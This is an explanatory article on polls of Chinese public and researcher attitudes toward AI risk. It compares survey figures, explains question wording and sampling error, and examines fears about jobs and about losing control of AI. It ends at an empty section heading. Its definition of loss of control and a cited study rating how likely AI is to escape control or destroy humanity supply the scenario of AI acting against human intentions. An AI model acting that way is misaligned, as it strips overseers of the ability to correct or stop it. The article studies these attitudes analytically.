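# Surveys of Chinese Public and Researcher Attitudes Toward AI Risk

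## What claim about China are the surveys used to test?

In surveys of Chinese attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) risk, people in China say what benefits they expect from AI, what worries them and what limits they want. The polling company Ipsos has run one of the largest every year since 2022, and academics and independent researchers have run smaller ones. Chinese respondents are among the most favourable toward AI in the world. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 83% of them were excited by AI products, compared with 33% of Americans (Malay Mail, 2026). Far fewer surveys cover the possibility that AI could cause a disaster, and fewer still have reached the people in China who build it.

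Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of societies. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. It is one of several routes to catastrophe, since a person could also use an obedient system to build a weapon.

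This vocabulary does not translate neatly into Chinese. Gittings (2025) writes in *Existential Risk* that the usual Chinese term for "existential risk", *shengcun fengxian*, appears mostly in translations and summaries of foreign research. The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as the American think tank SCSP (2026) pointed out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* A respondent who wants more AI *anquan* may be thinking of runaway machines, online fraud, or threats to the state.

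### The claim and its uses

The surveys are used to test a claim, common in American arguments over AI policy, that people and institutions in China do not take severe AI risk seriously. A short name for this claim is "risk-dismissive China". Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, offered a version of it to a House committee in June 2025. When a congressman asked whether too much attention to safety could slow the United States down, Mahnken said it could, and voiced a "suspicion" that there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about the risks (U.S. Congress, 2025). Fox Business' report on the hearing, *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, went further, stating in its own voice that China "likely has no such fears over safety".

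In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) sets out an argument he often hears, in four steps: America must slow down before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control; it cannot slow down unless China does; China won't; therefore America can't. What Chinese people and officials believe about the danger bears on whether China would slow down, but doesn't settle it, because a government can see the danger clearly and still race if it fears losing the race more.

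David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", brought polls into the argument in November 2025, when he blamed public distrust of AI on a network of wealthy donors who fund warnings of doom. As evidence that their money had reshaped American opinion, he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he cited the same figures while warning that a "fit of pessimism" and too many state laws could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). Chinese state media have also used such numbers. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) attributes a 69% result to practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society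 used to rapid change.

The bluntest form of the claim, that nobody in China is talking about the risks of AI, is false. In AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, a researcher collected more than 60 mainland media pieces on four Western essays about advanced AI and found many of the summaries urgent and credible. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a compilation of public statements in which leaders in both countries voice concern about loss of control. But articles and quotations can only establish that a view exists, and measuring how common it is requires asking a sample of people the right questions.

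### Four claims in one

"China dismisses AI risk" bundles together four claims, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

| Part of the claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The public sees little danger in AI | Most respondents see almost no chance of severe harm when a pollster asks about severe harm | Many call a catastrophe plausible, or name dangers that worry them, even while they welcome AI |
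| Chinese AI researchers reject catastrophic risk | Most researchers in a broad sample put the chance of catastrophe at or near zero | Many put it too high to ignore, or call for work to prevent it |
| People in China oppose limits on AI | Majorities reject regulation and safety requirements as well as a pause | Majorities back binding rules, whatever they think of a pause |
| These attitudes explain what the state does | Policy moves after opinion moves, or officials demonstrably act on it | Officials set policy without regard to opinion, or mould opinion to fit the policy |

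Members of the Chinese public may be calm about AI for different reasons. Some may think it could never do severe harm, while others may think it could but that the authorities would stop it. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (Lily Kuo, The Straits Times, 2026) reports that doomsday warnings seem remote and distinctly Western to many in China, and suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue system by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (CNA, 2026) reports that policymakers there largely regard AI as powerful but governable. That confidence may be misplaced, but it differs from believing there is nothing to control, and a pollster who asks only "how worried are you?" will record the same answer for both beliefs.

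*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which directly disputes Mahnken's remark, collects statements from three senior figures. One of them, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, has warned that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than they are. Another, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. These statements show that not every Chinese AI scientist rejects catastrophic risk. They cannot show what most Chinese AI scientists think, because the three were chosen for being among the most vocal on safety. Surveys of researchers could show this, but few exist.

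The word "limits" covers measures as different as labelling rules and a worldwide halt to development, and someone can support some of these while opposing others, as events in September 2026 showed. After Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, and other executives called for a slowdown, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that "fear-mongering" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to People's Daily's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an essay that same weekend on six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. According to SCSP, Chen's remedies were stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information,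 and better monitoring. So opposition to a pause is weak evidence that someone opposes limits, and no evidence that they see no danger.

The effect of attitudes on state action is the hardest part of the claim to test, and opinion surveys alone cannot test it. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, suggested that lower concern might partly explain why China's stance on AI risk was so unclear. There is some evidence that Chinese officials listen to citizens. Chen, Pan and Xu (2014), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, sent online requests to 2,103 county governments and found about a third of them responsive. Threats of collective action, or of complaints to higher levels of government, raised the rate. *Policy responsiveness and its administrative organisation in China* (2024), published in Policy & Politics, reported that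 responsiveness improves when the agency in charge has strong political authority and shares the citizens' interests. Both studies are about local government, however, so they are only weak evidence that public attitudes influence how fast the leadership in Beijing decides to develop AI.

The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang takes the other side. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) argues that the state sets AI policy from the top and has dismantled the groups that might turn private worry into public pressure, so the lack of public resistance is a product of "control, not consent". If Wang is right, low concern in a poll could be an effect of policy instead of its cause. Finding that opinion and policy agree would then prove very little, and researchers would need to know which came first.

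### Who answers, and what they answer

The surveys cover three populations. The big international studies poll the general public, or the part of it that answers internet polls. Corvino and Li surveyed elite students at Peking and Tsinghua, two universities whose graduates often go on to positions of influence. Very few surveys include AI researchers. Results from one group cannot be assumed to hold for another. Corvino and Li warn that their students' answers do not extend to the wider population, and a researcher who reads technical papers on the failures of AI systems knows things that the average smartphone user does not.

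The questions, too, measure different things:

- **Excitement** is a feeling about AI products and services.
- **Net benefit** is an overall verdict. A net-benefit question asks whether AI brings more benefits than drawbacks, or more good than harm.
- **Everyday worry** is concern about what AI may do to the respondent's own life.
- **Belief in catastrophe** is a judgement about whether AI could kill people on a vast scale or threaten the human race.

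These are easy to confuse, partly because the same figure happens to appear in two polls. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products excited them. The 83% that Sacks cited came from a question about net benefit in an earlier poll.

An invented respondent shows why holding one of the four attitudes need not mean holding the others. Suppose an accountant in Wuhan expects AI to bring better medicine and faster growth, fears that it will take over accounting within a few years, and gives it a 5% chance of causing human extinction. The accountant would say they are excited about AI and that it will do more good than harm, since that is by far the likelier outcome. They would also say they are very worried about AI in daily life. They would answer no if asked whether AI is likely to wipe out humanity, because 5% is not "likely". But a 5% chance of losing everyone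 is enormous, and the accountant may well want the government to do something about it.

The answer to the net-benefit question also depends on more than how likely a respondent thinks extinction is. Let B be the good AI does if all goes well and L the loss if it ends in extinction. A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and weighs outcomes by their probability will call AI beneficial on balance if 0.95 × B is greater than 0.05 × L, which means the loss is less than 19 times the gain. Someone who also puts the chance at 5% but thinks the loss would be 20 times the gain will answer the other way. Most people probably don't do this calculation. If everyone in a country thought like the accountant, 100% would call AI beneficial on balance, and all of them would believe in a serious risk of extinction.

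The inference also fails in the other direction, since a person who thinks extinction by AI is pure fantasy may still expect more harm than good because of lost jobs and floods of fake video. Roytburg quotes Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, as saying that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and job loss. If so, the low American score that Sacks cited is, like the high Chinese score, weak evidence of whether people believe in doom.

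Survey respondents do hold such mixed views. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness about AI were almost equally common worldwide, and that the same people often felt both. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that AI researchers, in the largest survey of them, also gave non-negligible odds to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. An essay in Asterisk gives a reason to be especially careful when interpreting attitudes in China. Many people there remember the nationwide layoffs of the 1990s, so an observer may be unable to tell enthusiasm for AI from fear of it.

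### Online panels, weighting and the margin of error

Even a well-chosen question yields a national figure only if the people who answer resemble the nation. The standard way to achieve this is a random sample, in which everyone has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center, for instance, recruits its American respondents by drawing home addresses at random, which gives nearly all adults a chance of entering the survey. Pollsters using an online opt-in panel instead draw their sample from people who have signed up to answer internet surveys, often for a small reward. Gallup points out that these panels miss everyone without internet access, along with other groups that are hard to define. The resulting distortion is called coverage error.

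Pollsters try to correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits such as age or education. For example, graduates might make up 20% of a country's adults but 60% of an online sample. If 90% of the graduates in the sample and 70% of the others think that AI does more good than harm, the raw result is 82%. Weighting graduates down to 20% of the sample lowers the result to 74%. But the non-graduates who join internet panels may like technology more than those who don't. If only 55% of all non-graduates think that AI does more good than harm, the correct national figure is 62%, and the weighted poll is still 12 points too high. Weighting corrects for the traits that pollsters have measured, but it assumes that people who share those traits think alike whether or not they join panels.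 Such assumptions are strong, and OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, notes that many researchers worry about how much opt-in results depend on them.

Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) checked three randomly recruited panels and three opt-in samples in the United States against government benchmarks on 28 subjects. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the random panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. The opt-in samples had much larger errors on some subjects, such as overstating the share of adults who received food stamps by 16 points.

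The "plus or minus 3 points" reported with many polls covers none of this, because a margin of error measures only the error due to chance in drawing a random sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. For 1,000 people and an even split, that is about 3 points. The margin does not apply to opt-in online polls, according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, and even for random samples it leaves out errors from badly designed questions or poor interviewing.

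Dominitz and Manski (2024) want pollsters to report a total margin of error instead, based on mean squared error, which adds the square of any systematic bias to the variance from random sampling. A larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias. With 1,000 respondents, the typical random error is about 1.6 points. If the panel also overstates favourable views by 8 points, the total error is √(1.6² + 8²), or 8.2 points. Ten times as many respondents would reduce the total only to 8.0.

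Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* found from 10,443 American election polls that a stated margin of error of 3 points is closer to 6 in practice. An error of that size would barely affect the 44-point gap between China and the United States that Sacks cited, but it could easily overturn a finding based on a five-point difference. A panel in China could have a larger error than these American polls.

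## How much more favourable to AI is the Chinese public than other publics?

The most recent large comparison is the 2026 edition of the AI Monitor, an annual survey by Ipsos. Between 20 March and 3 April, Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 in mainland China. It asked whether they agreed with statements about "products and services using artificial intelligence".

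| Share who agree that AI products and services | China | United States | 32-country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| have more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% | 55% |
| make them excited | 83% | 33% | 51% |
| make them nervous | 40% | 64% | 50% |

China is 47 points ahead of the United States on benefits and 50 points ahead on excitement. The gap in nervousness is about half as large, at 24 points, mostly because Americans are unusually nervous. The United States is 14 points above the 32-country average on nervousness, and China is 10 points below it. On benefits and excitement, nearly two thirds of the gap comes from China's distance above the average.

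Chinese respondents stand out more for their enthusiasm than for their calm. They were the most excited of any country in the survey, but respondents in Israel (30%), Japan (31%) and Poland (37%) were less likely to be nervous. Because 83% of the Chinese sample were excited and 40% were nervous, at least 23% must have been both. The American figures add up to only 97%, so they do not show how many Americans, if any, were both.

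### Countries that resemble China

China is less unusual than American commentators' usual comparison with the United States suggests. India, Indonesia and Thailand all came close to China on benefits in 2026. The Chinese sample was roughly 1,000 people from an online panel, so a lead of a few points over any of them means little. In its Asia-Pacific summary, Ipsos (2026) contrasts these four countries with Australia, where 36% were excited and 67% nervous, and New Zealand, where 40% were excited and 65% nervous.

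Indonesia may be the closest match to China. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), plots excitement against nervousness for the countries in the 2025 Ipsos survey. China and Indonesia had the highest excitement, and fewer than half of respondents in each country were nervous. An explanation based only on something unique to China would not account for Indonesia's similar result.

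Nor is this simply a divide between Asia and the West. Japanese respondents were neither very excited nor very nervous in 2026. National income separates countries better, according to a second large survey. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped to fund the study. They asked respondents how the benefits of AI compared with the risks "for you personally". Half of those in emerging economies answered that the benefits were greater, compared with 38% in advanced economies. (The researchers follow the International Monetary Fund in counting China as an emerging economy.)

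China scored 69%, still well above the emerging-economy average. Only Nigeria scored higher, with 74%. Egypt followed with 61%, then India and Saudi Arabia with 55% each. The richer Asian countries were much closer to the West. South Korea scored 49%, Singapore 47% and Japan 41%, compared with 35% in the United States and 30% in Australia, which came last.

China looks more exceptional in this study than in the Ipsos survey, partly because the researchers did not poll Indonesia or Thailand, two of the countries most like it, and partly because India, which Ipsos found close to China, was 14 points behind. Indian opinion may also be less settled. Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of Indians who thought the benefits outweighed the risks had fallen from 72% to 55% in two years. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness rose by 14 points in India between the 2024 and 2025 Ipsos surveys,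 more than in any other country.

The choice of countries affects the international averages too. Gillespie and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people in each country, whatever its population, and 30 of their 47 countries were advanced economies. Their overall figure of 42% is therefore closer to opinion in rich countries than to opinion worldwide. China is 27 points above that figure, but the gap between China and the world's population as a whole could be different.

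### The trend since 2022

When Ipsos began the series in 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI had more benefits than drawbacks. The share was 83% in 2024, which David Sacks compared with 39% for the United States. Stanford HAI reports a nine-point rise between 2022 and 2025, which implies about 87% in 2025. The share was 85% in 2026. The 2025 figure is hard to check because Ipsos gave the Chinese data to Stanford and may not have published them itself.

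The international average followed a similar path, from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, 59% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. China's lead over it was 26 points in 2022 and 30 in 2026. Part of that small increase may come from changes in the list of countries, since the survey covered 30 in 2025 and 32 in 2026. China's drop of about two points between 2025 and 2026 is too small to indicate a turn in opinion.

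Excitement about AI has fallen more in the United States than in China. In the AI Index figures for 2025, 84% of respondents in China and 38% in the United States were excited about AI, according to *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. A year later, the figures were 83% and 33%. The gap grew by four points because Americans became less excited.

Gillespie and colleagues found a different trend. They surveyed 17 of their countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and repeated some of the questions two years later. Across those countries, the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 50% to 41%. On their seven-point scale, where 4 means that benefits and risks balance, the Chinese average fell from 5.4 to 5.2 and the American average from 4.0 to 3.7. Between 2022 and 2024, then, Chinese opinion improved slightly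 in the Ipsos surveys and worsened slightly in those by Gillespie and colleagues. Both changes are small, and both surveys drew a new sample each time. The safest reading is that the Chinese public was strongly favourable before most people had used a chatbot and has remained so.

Worry about AI, however, did diverge. In late 2022, average worry was 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 in both China and the United States. Two years later, the American average had risen to 3.0 and the Chinese average had fallen to 2.4. China was the only one of the 17 countries where the average fell. On this measure, the gap between the two publics is recent, and most of it arose because Americans grew more worried.

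### The source of the 69% figure

In September 2026, Xinhua attributed its 69% figure to an unnamed "recent survey". This is almost certainly the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, which gives the same figure for the share of Chinese respondents who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. A New York Times article had used the figure six months earlier. New Savanna's blog post *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes the passage, in which the reporter Vivian Wang attributes figures of 69% for China and 35% for the United States to a KPMG survey of 47 countries. Both figures appear in the study by Gillespie and colleagues.

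If so, the survey was almost 20 months old when Xinhua's item appeared, as its interviews had ended in mid-January 2025. Ipsos had a newer and more favourable figure of 85%. The two companies asked different questions, so the gap between their figures doesn't show that Chinese enthusiasm had collapsed or that one of them had made a mistake.

Results within the Melbourne study are also easy to mix up, because it contains another 69% for China. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), University of Melbourne and KPMG's short summary of the Chinese results, which has the same title as the full report, gives 69% as the share who believe that current safeguards are sufficient. A person could hold that view and still think that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, or the reverse.

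The summary also reports that only 10% of Chinese respondents thought the risks of AI were greater than the benefits, which leaves 21% who thought the two were about equal. Yet 67% were at least moderately concerned about bad outcomes from AI, though this was the lowest share in any of the 47 countries. Even if all 31% who did not expect a net benefit were concerned, another 36% of the sample must have been concerned and still expected a net benefit. That is more than half of the 69% who expected one.

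The 69% includes everyone who said that the benefits "slightly" outweigh, outweigh or "strongly" outweigh the risks, answers that count as 5, 6 and 7 on the researchers' seven-point scale. The whole Chinese sample averaged 5.1 across all the kinds of AI in the survey, including the 31% who did not expect a net benefit. The favourable 69% must therefore have averaged between about 5.7 and 6.0, close to the plain "outweigh". The American average was 3.7, slightly on the pessimistic side of the scale's midpoint of 4, where benefits and risks are equal.

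### Trust in AI

Some pollsters ask about trust instead of benefits. Edelman, an American communications firm that runs an annual survey of trust in institutions, found in 2025 that 72% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans, according to 凤凰网. In another Edelman poll, the Chinese figure was 87%. Journalists quote either figure, but they come from different surveys, so the 15-point difference is not evidence that trust grew.

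Gillespie and colleagues define trust more narrowly, as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to an AI system by relying on its output or giving it personal information. By that definition, 68% of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 41% of Americans. China ranked fourth, behind Nigeria (79%), India (76%) and Egypt (71%).

The same study shows how much the definition of trust matters. Across all 47 countries, 58% of respondents regarded AI systems as trustworthy, but only 46% were willing to trust them. The researchers attribute the gap to risk, which people take on when they rely on a system but not when they merely judge it trustworthy. A pollster who only asks people whether they "trust AI" can't tell which of the two they mean.

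### Why the size of the gap depends on the question

Chinese respondents answered all of these questions more favourably than Americans did, but the gap varied widely.

| Survey | Measure | China | United States | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2026 | Excited about AI products | 83% | 33% | 50 |
| Ipsos, 2026 | More benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% | 47 |
| Edelman, 2025 | Trust AI | 72% | 32% | 40 |
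| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | Benefits outweigh risks | 69% | 35% | 34 |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | Willing to trust AI | 68% | 41% | 27 |

The largest gap is nearly twice the smallest. Some of the variation may come from when the surveys took place and who answered them, but much of it probably comes from how the questions were designed.

The clearest case is the gap between Ipsos's 85% and Gillespie and colleagues' 69% for what sounds like the same opinion. Ipsos asks people whether they agree or disagree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, so someone who thinks the two are equal has no answer that fits and may well lean towards agreeing. Gillespie and colleagues offer a middle option, which 21% of their Chinese respondents chose. Without it, the favourable share could have been anywhere from 69%, if all of these people had chosen risk, to 90%, if they had all chosen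 benefit.

The two surveys can be roughly compared by leaving out people who chose the middle option. In China, 69% thought the benefits were greater and 10% thought the risks were, which gives 69 / (69 + 10), or 87%. Across all 47 countries, the shares were 42% and 32%, which gives 57%. The Ipsos figures closest in time are 83% for China and 55% for the average in 2024, and about 87% and 59% in 2025. The surveys covered different lists of countries, so a match this close is partly luck. Still, it suggests that the two pollsters found similar opinions and that the middle option explains most of the difference between their headline figures.

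The wording also differs in other ways. "Drawbacks" is milder than "risks" and could refer only to minor annoyances, such as an irritating chatbot. Ipsos asks about products and services, so people may think of things they have chosen to use. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of four subjects: AI that generates text and images, AI in healthcare, AI that helps managers hire and promote staff, or AI in general. Their results for China combine about 250 people per subject. Worldwide, 52% were willing to trust AI in healthcare but only 42% in decisions about staff, so a survey about healthcare alone would probably have made every country look more favourable to AI.

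Acceptance figures also depend on which answers pollsters count as acceptance. In the summary of the Chinese results, the 92% who "accept or approve of AI" include people who accept it only "moderately". The worldwide figure is 72% on the same basis, but 33% when counting only those who accept AI "highly" or "completely".

Questions about emotions raise a similar problem. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so a person can report both. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports a 2025 survey of 25 countries, not including China, that asked in a single question whether people were more excited or more concerned. More respondents were mainly concerned than mainly excited. If Ipsos's Chinese respondents had answered Pew's question, the 23% or more who felt both emotions would have had to say which was stronger or that the two were equal, and the share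 recorded as excited would almost certainly have been below 83%.

These choices can greatly change a country's rank, as they did for Japan. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, only 31% of Japanese respondents agreed that AI products made them nervous, one of the lowest shares anywhere. A little over a year earlier, Gillespie and colleagues had asked people how worried they felt on a five-point scale, and 70% of Japanese respondents chose "moderately" or above. Worry in Japan is unlikely to have fallen that much in so short a time. A better explanation may be that Japanese respondents tend not to agree with survey statements of any kind but are still willing to choose "moderately" on a scale. According to Stanford HAI's web summary, Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement in 2025 across eight different statements about AI, both favourable and unfavourable.

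Israel's position shifts in the same way. Of the three countries less nervous than China in the Ipsos survey, Israel was the least nervous, yet its average worry in the Melbourne study was 3.0 out of 5, the same as in the United States. China's average of 2.4 was the lowest of the 17 countries the study tracked over time. The Ipsos results are therefore weak evidence that the Israeli and Japanese publics are calmer about AI than the Chinese public.

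The two surveys produced almost the same results in China. Ipsos found that 83% of respondents were excited and 40% nervous, while Gillespie and colleagues found that more than 80% were excited and 43% worried. Because the surveys used different wording and scales, the high excitement and moderate unease are unlikely to result from how one pollster phrased its questions. However, both surveys used online samples, so they would share any error from who joins internet panels in China.

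## What does the Chinese public fear from AI, and what limits does it support?

In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 52% of Chinese workers thought it likely that AI would replace their current job within five years, compared with 25% in the United States and 35% across all the countries surveyed. Chinese respondents were still far more excited about AI than Americans and far more positive about its benefits, and 55% expected it to improve the job market.

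### How people can fear for their jobs and expect a better job market

The two figures may describe mostly different people. If 52% of a group hold one view and 55% hold another, as few as 7% could hold both. The real minimum is a little different, because the first question covered only workers and the second covered everyone. Even so, a person could consistently hold both views. A translator may expect software to take over translation within five years and also expect companies that save money on translation to hire more people for other work. People who expect to find another job quickly are also less afraid of losing one.

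Chinese state media encourage this view. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) describes a run of upbeat People's Daily articles that presented data labelling, AI video generation and training industrial robots as new sources of work. The newspaper has also called for a system of "lifelong learning", which puts retraining ahead of protecting existing jobs.

A Chinese survey gives some direct evidence that anxiety and confidence go together. The survey arm of the internet company Tencent ran it with a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, and 刘 (2026) reports the results for China News Service in *AI会不会抢走工作？* ("Will AI take our jobs?"). People who used AI skilfully scored 10.8 points higher than beginners on an index of personal anxiety, and 20.3 points higher on an index of confidence that they could adapt. This doesn't show that learning to use AI makes people anxious,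 because skilled users may be more likely to work in offices, where AI can already do more of the work.

In the same survey, 54.3% of respondents worried that AI would take their job, and 62.0% worried that someone who understood AI better would replace them, so at least 16% had both worries. The two worries give people reasons to want different things from the government. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to want it kept out, while those who expect to lose out to a more skilled colleague have a reason to take a course and may want AI to be cheap and easy to get. Tencent sells AI products, so the second worry suits its business better, but more than half of respondents still reported the first.

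### How widespread job fears are

Other surveys give different pictures of how China compares with the United States, and of whether Chinese fears are growing.

| Survey | Who answered | What they thought or feared | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2026 | Workers | AI is likely to replace their job within five years | 52% | 25% |
| S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) | Adults who use the internet | AI might replace their job | About half | About half |
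| Tencent and Fudan, 2026 | Respondents in China | Worried that AI will take their job | 54.3% | Not covered |
| Survey cited by Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* | More than 7,000 people in China | Concerned about AI displacing jobs | 39.44% | Not covered |

The two-to-one gap between China and the United States in the Ipsos survey disappears in the S&P Global survey, which asked whether AI "might" replace respondents' jobs, not whether it was likely to do so within five years. More people should agree with the weaker wording, and the American share is indeed about twice as high as in the Ipsos survey, but the Chinese share is almost the same. Perhaps most Chinese respondents who think AI could replace them also think it will happen soon. Or the difference may come from the samples, since one survey covered workers and the other covered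 adults online, some of whom have no job to lose. About half of the Chinese respondents in both surveys saw a threat to their jobs, at least as high a share as among Americans. Two thirds of respondents in South Korea and India felt at risk in the S&P Global survey, so China is not unusually fearful by Asian standards.

Wei, a former correspondent for China's state broadcaster, argues that young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese people do. In a Harvard poll, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought that AI threatened their job prospects, but much of the Chinese evidence is about awareness, use and trust. A person can use AI every day and trust it while expecting it to take their job, so these figures cannot show which country's young people feel more threatened.

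Surveys and news reports show that fear for jobs is common in China, but they do not settle whether it is rising. In the survey of more than 7,000 people that Wei cites, concern about job displacement fell from 60.5% to 39.44% in a year. Chance alone would rarely move a figure by more than two points in a random sample of that size, so either opinion changed a great deal, or the questions or the kind of people who answered did. *AI Fears Rise in China Over Robots and Job Security* (Wong, 2026) reported in October that anxiety over automation was quickly overtaking environmental concerns in Chinese public opinion, but that ranking could change because people became more afraid of automation or because they became less worried about pollution. In August, *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (ABC News, 2026) also described anxiety among workers, and noted that some economists thought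 the state's support for AI might weaken the economy.

In the survey cited by Wei, the risk respondents chose most often (45.79%) was that relying too much on AI would weaken people's own abilities. This risk comes from people continuing to use a product that works well.

Ipsos found a similar mixture of use and doubt in its 2026 survey, in which 79% of Chinese respondents said that they did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway, the highest share of any country. People who distrust AI but never use it cannot truthfully agree with that statement, so China may rank first as much because of heavy use as because of doubt. The figure also implies that at least 79% of Ipsos's Chinese sample used AI tools, compared with just over 54% of the people in the survey that Wei cites. The two surveys may have defined use differently, but the size of the gap suggests that Ipsos reached an unusually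 large share of AI users.

### Fears of losing control

These answers don't show whether people in China think AI could escape human control, and polls on that subject are much scarcer than polls on jobs. One study that did ask, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), compared 60 people from China with 52 from Germany.

The researchers, based at RWTH Aachen University, wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or become within ten years. Each participant rated a random 15 of them on how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally if it came true, how useful it would be, and how positively they felt about it overall. The researchers converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to +100, where 0 is neutral.

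| Statement about AI in ten years | Likelihood, China | Likelihood, Germany | Personal risk, China | Personal risk, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans can no longer control it | −37 | 0 | +7 | +70 |
| It destroys humanity | −19 | −54 | +14 | −21 |
| It considers humans a threat | −23 | −41 | +6 | +41 |
| It is more intelligent than humans | +7 | +39 | +40 | +15 |
| Criminals misuse it | +56 | +47 | +100 | +40 |
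| It destroys many jobs | +53 | +17 | +25 | +44 |
| It threatens my professional future | −33 | −13 | +10 | −4 |

On these figures, the Chinese participants thought a loss of control unlikely, about as improbable as AI developing a sense of humour (−37.5). The Germans, on average, were neutral about whether a loss of control would happen, but thought it would be very risky for them if it did. Both groups thought it unlikely that AI would destroy humanity, though the Germans were more confident that it would not.

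The sample is far too small to support such comparisons. With 60 people rating 15 of 71 statements each, about 13 Chinese participants rated any given statement, and about 11 Germans did. Individual ratings of likelihood varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 60 points in each country. The margin of error for the difference between the two national averages on a single statement is therefore about

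1.96 × √(62² / 13 + 64² / 11) ≈ 51 points.

Chance could easily have produced the 37-point gap on the likelihood of losing control and the 35-point gap on the destruction of humanity. The 64-point gap in the perceived risk of losing control is larger than chance would usually produce on a single statement. But across 71 statements, we would expect three or four gaps that large on any one measure even if the two populations agreed about everything. Brauner and colleagues also advise caution about the results for individual statements.

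The participants were also not typical of either country. The researchers recruited through their own social networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey on to friends, colleagues and relatives. Most of the Chinese participants were women, their median age was 28, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. They expected AI to destroy many jobs but not to threaten their own careers, whereas half of the Chinese workers in the larger Ipsos survey thought AI would probably replace them.

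Some answers are so odd that participants may not have answered the question the researchers meant to ask. The Chinese participants gave the destruction of humanity an overall value of −5, which is almost neutral. The Germans rated its personal risk at −21, or fairly safe, but few people can have thought that human extinction would leave them unharmed. The researchers asked how risky each event would be if it came true, but many participants may have rated an event as low in risk because they didn't believe it would happen. If so, the risk ratings mix an event's severity with its likelihood, and a low rating for loss of control could reflect disbelief, indifference or both.

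The averages across all 71 statements are based on many more answers. The Chinese participants saw less risk than the Germans (+4 vs. +18), more benefit (+22 vs. +7), and much more overall value (+20 vs. −12). They still considered risk when forming an opinion. Brauner and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how closely one rating follows another, to test how much a statement's overall value depended on its risk and benefit.

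- **In the Chinese sample**, risk and benefit had almost equal weight, at −0.46 and +0.48.
- **In the German sample**, benefit counted for about twice as much as risk, at +0.72 and −0.34.

The Chinese participants saw fewer risks than the Germans did, but when they thought something was risky, their opinion of it fell at least as much. These are the views of 60 well-connected graduates, but they do not fit the idea that people in China see the dangers and don't care.

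A 2022 study by Sindermann and others, cited by Brauner and colleagues, had similarly found that a Chinese sample accepted AI more readily than a German one but was not clearly less afraid of it.

### The pause-letter survey of 2023

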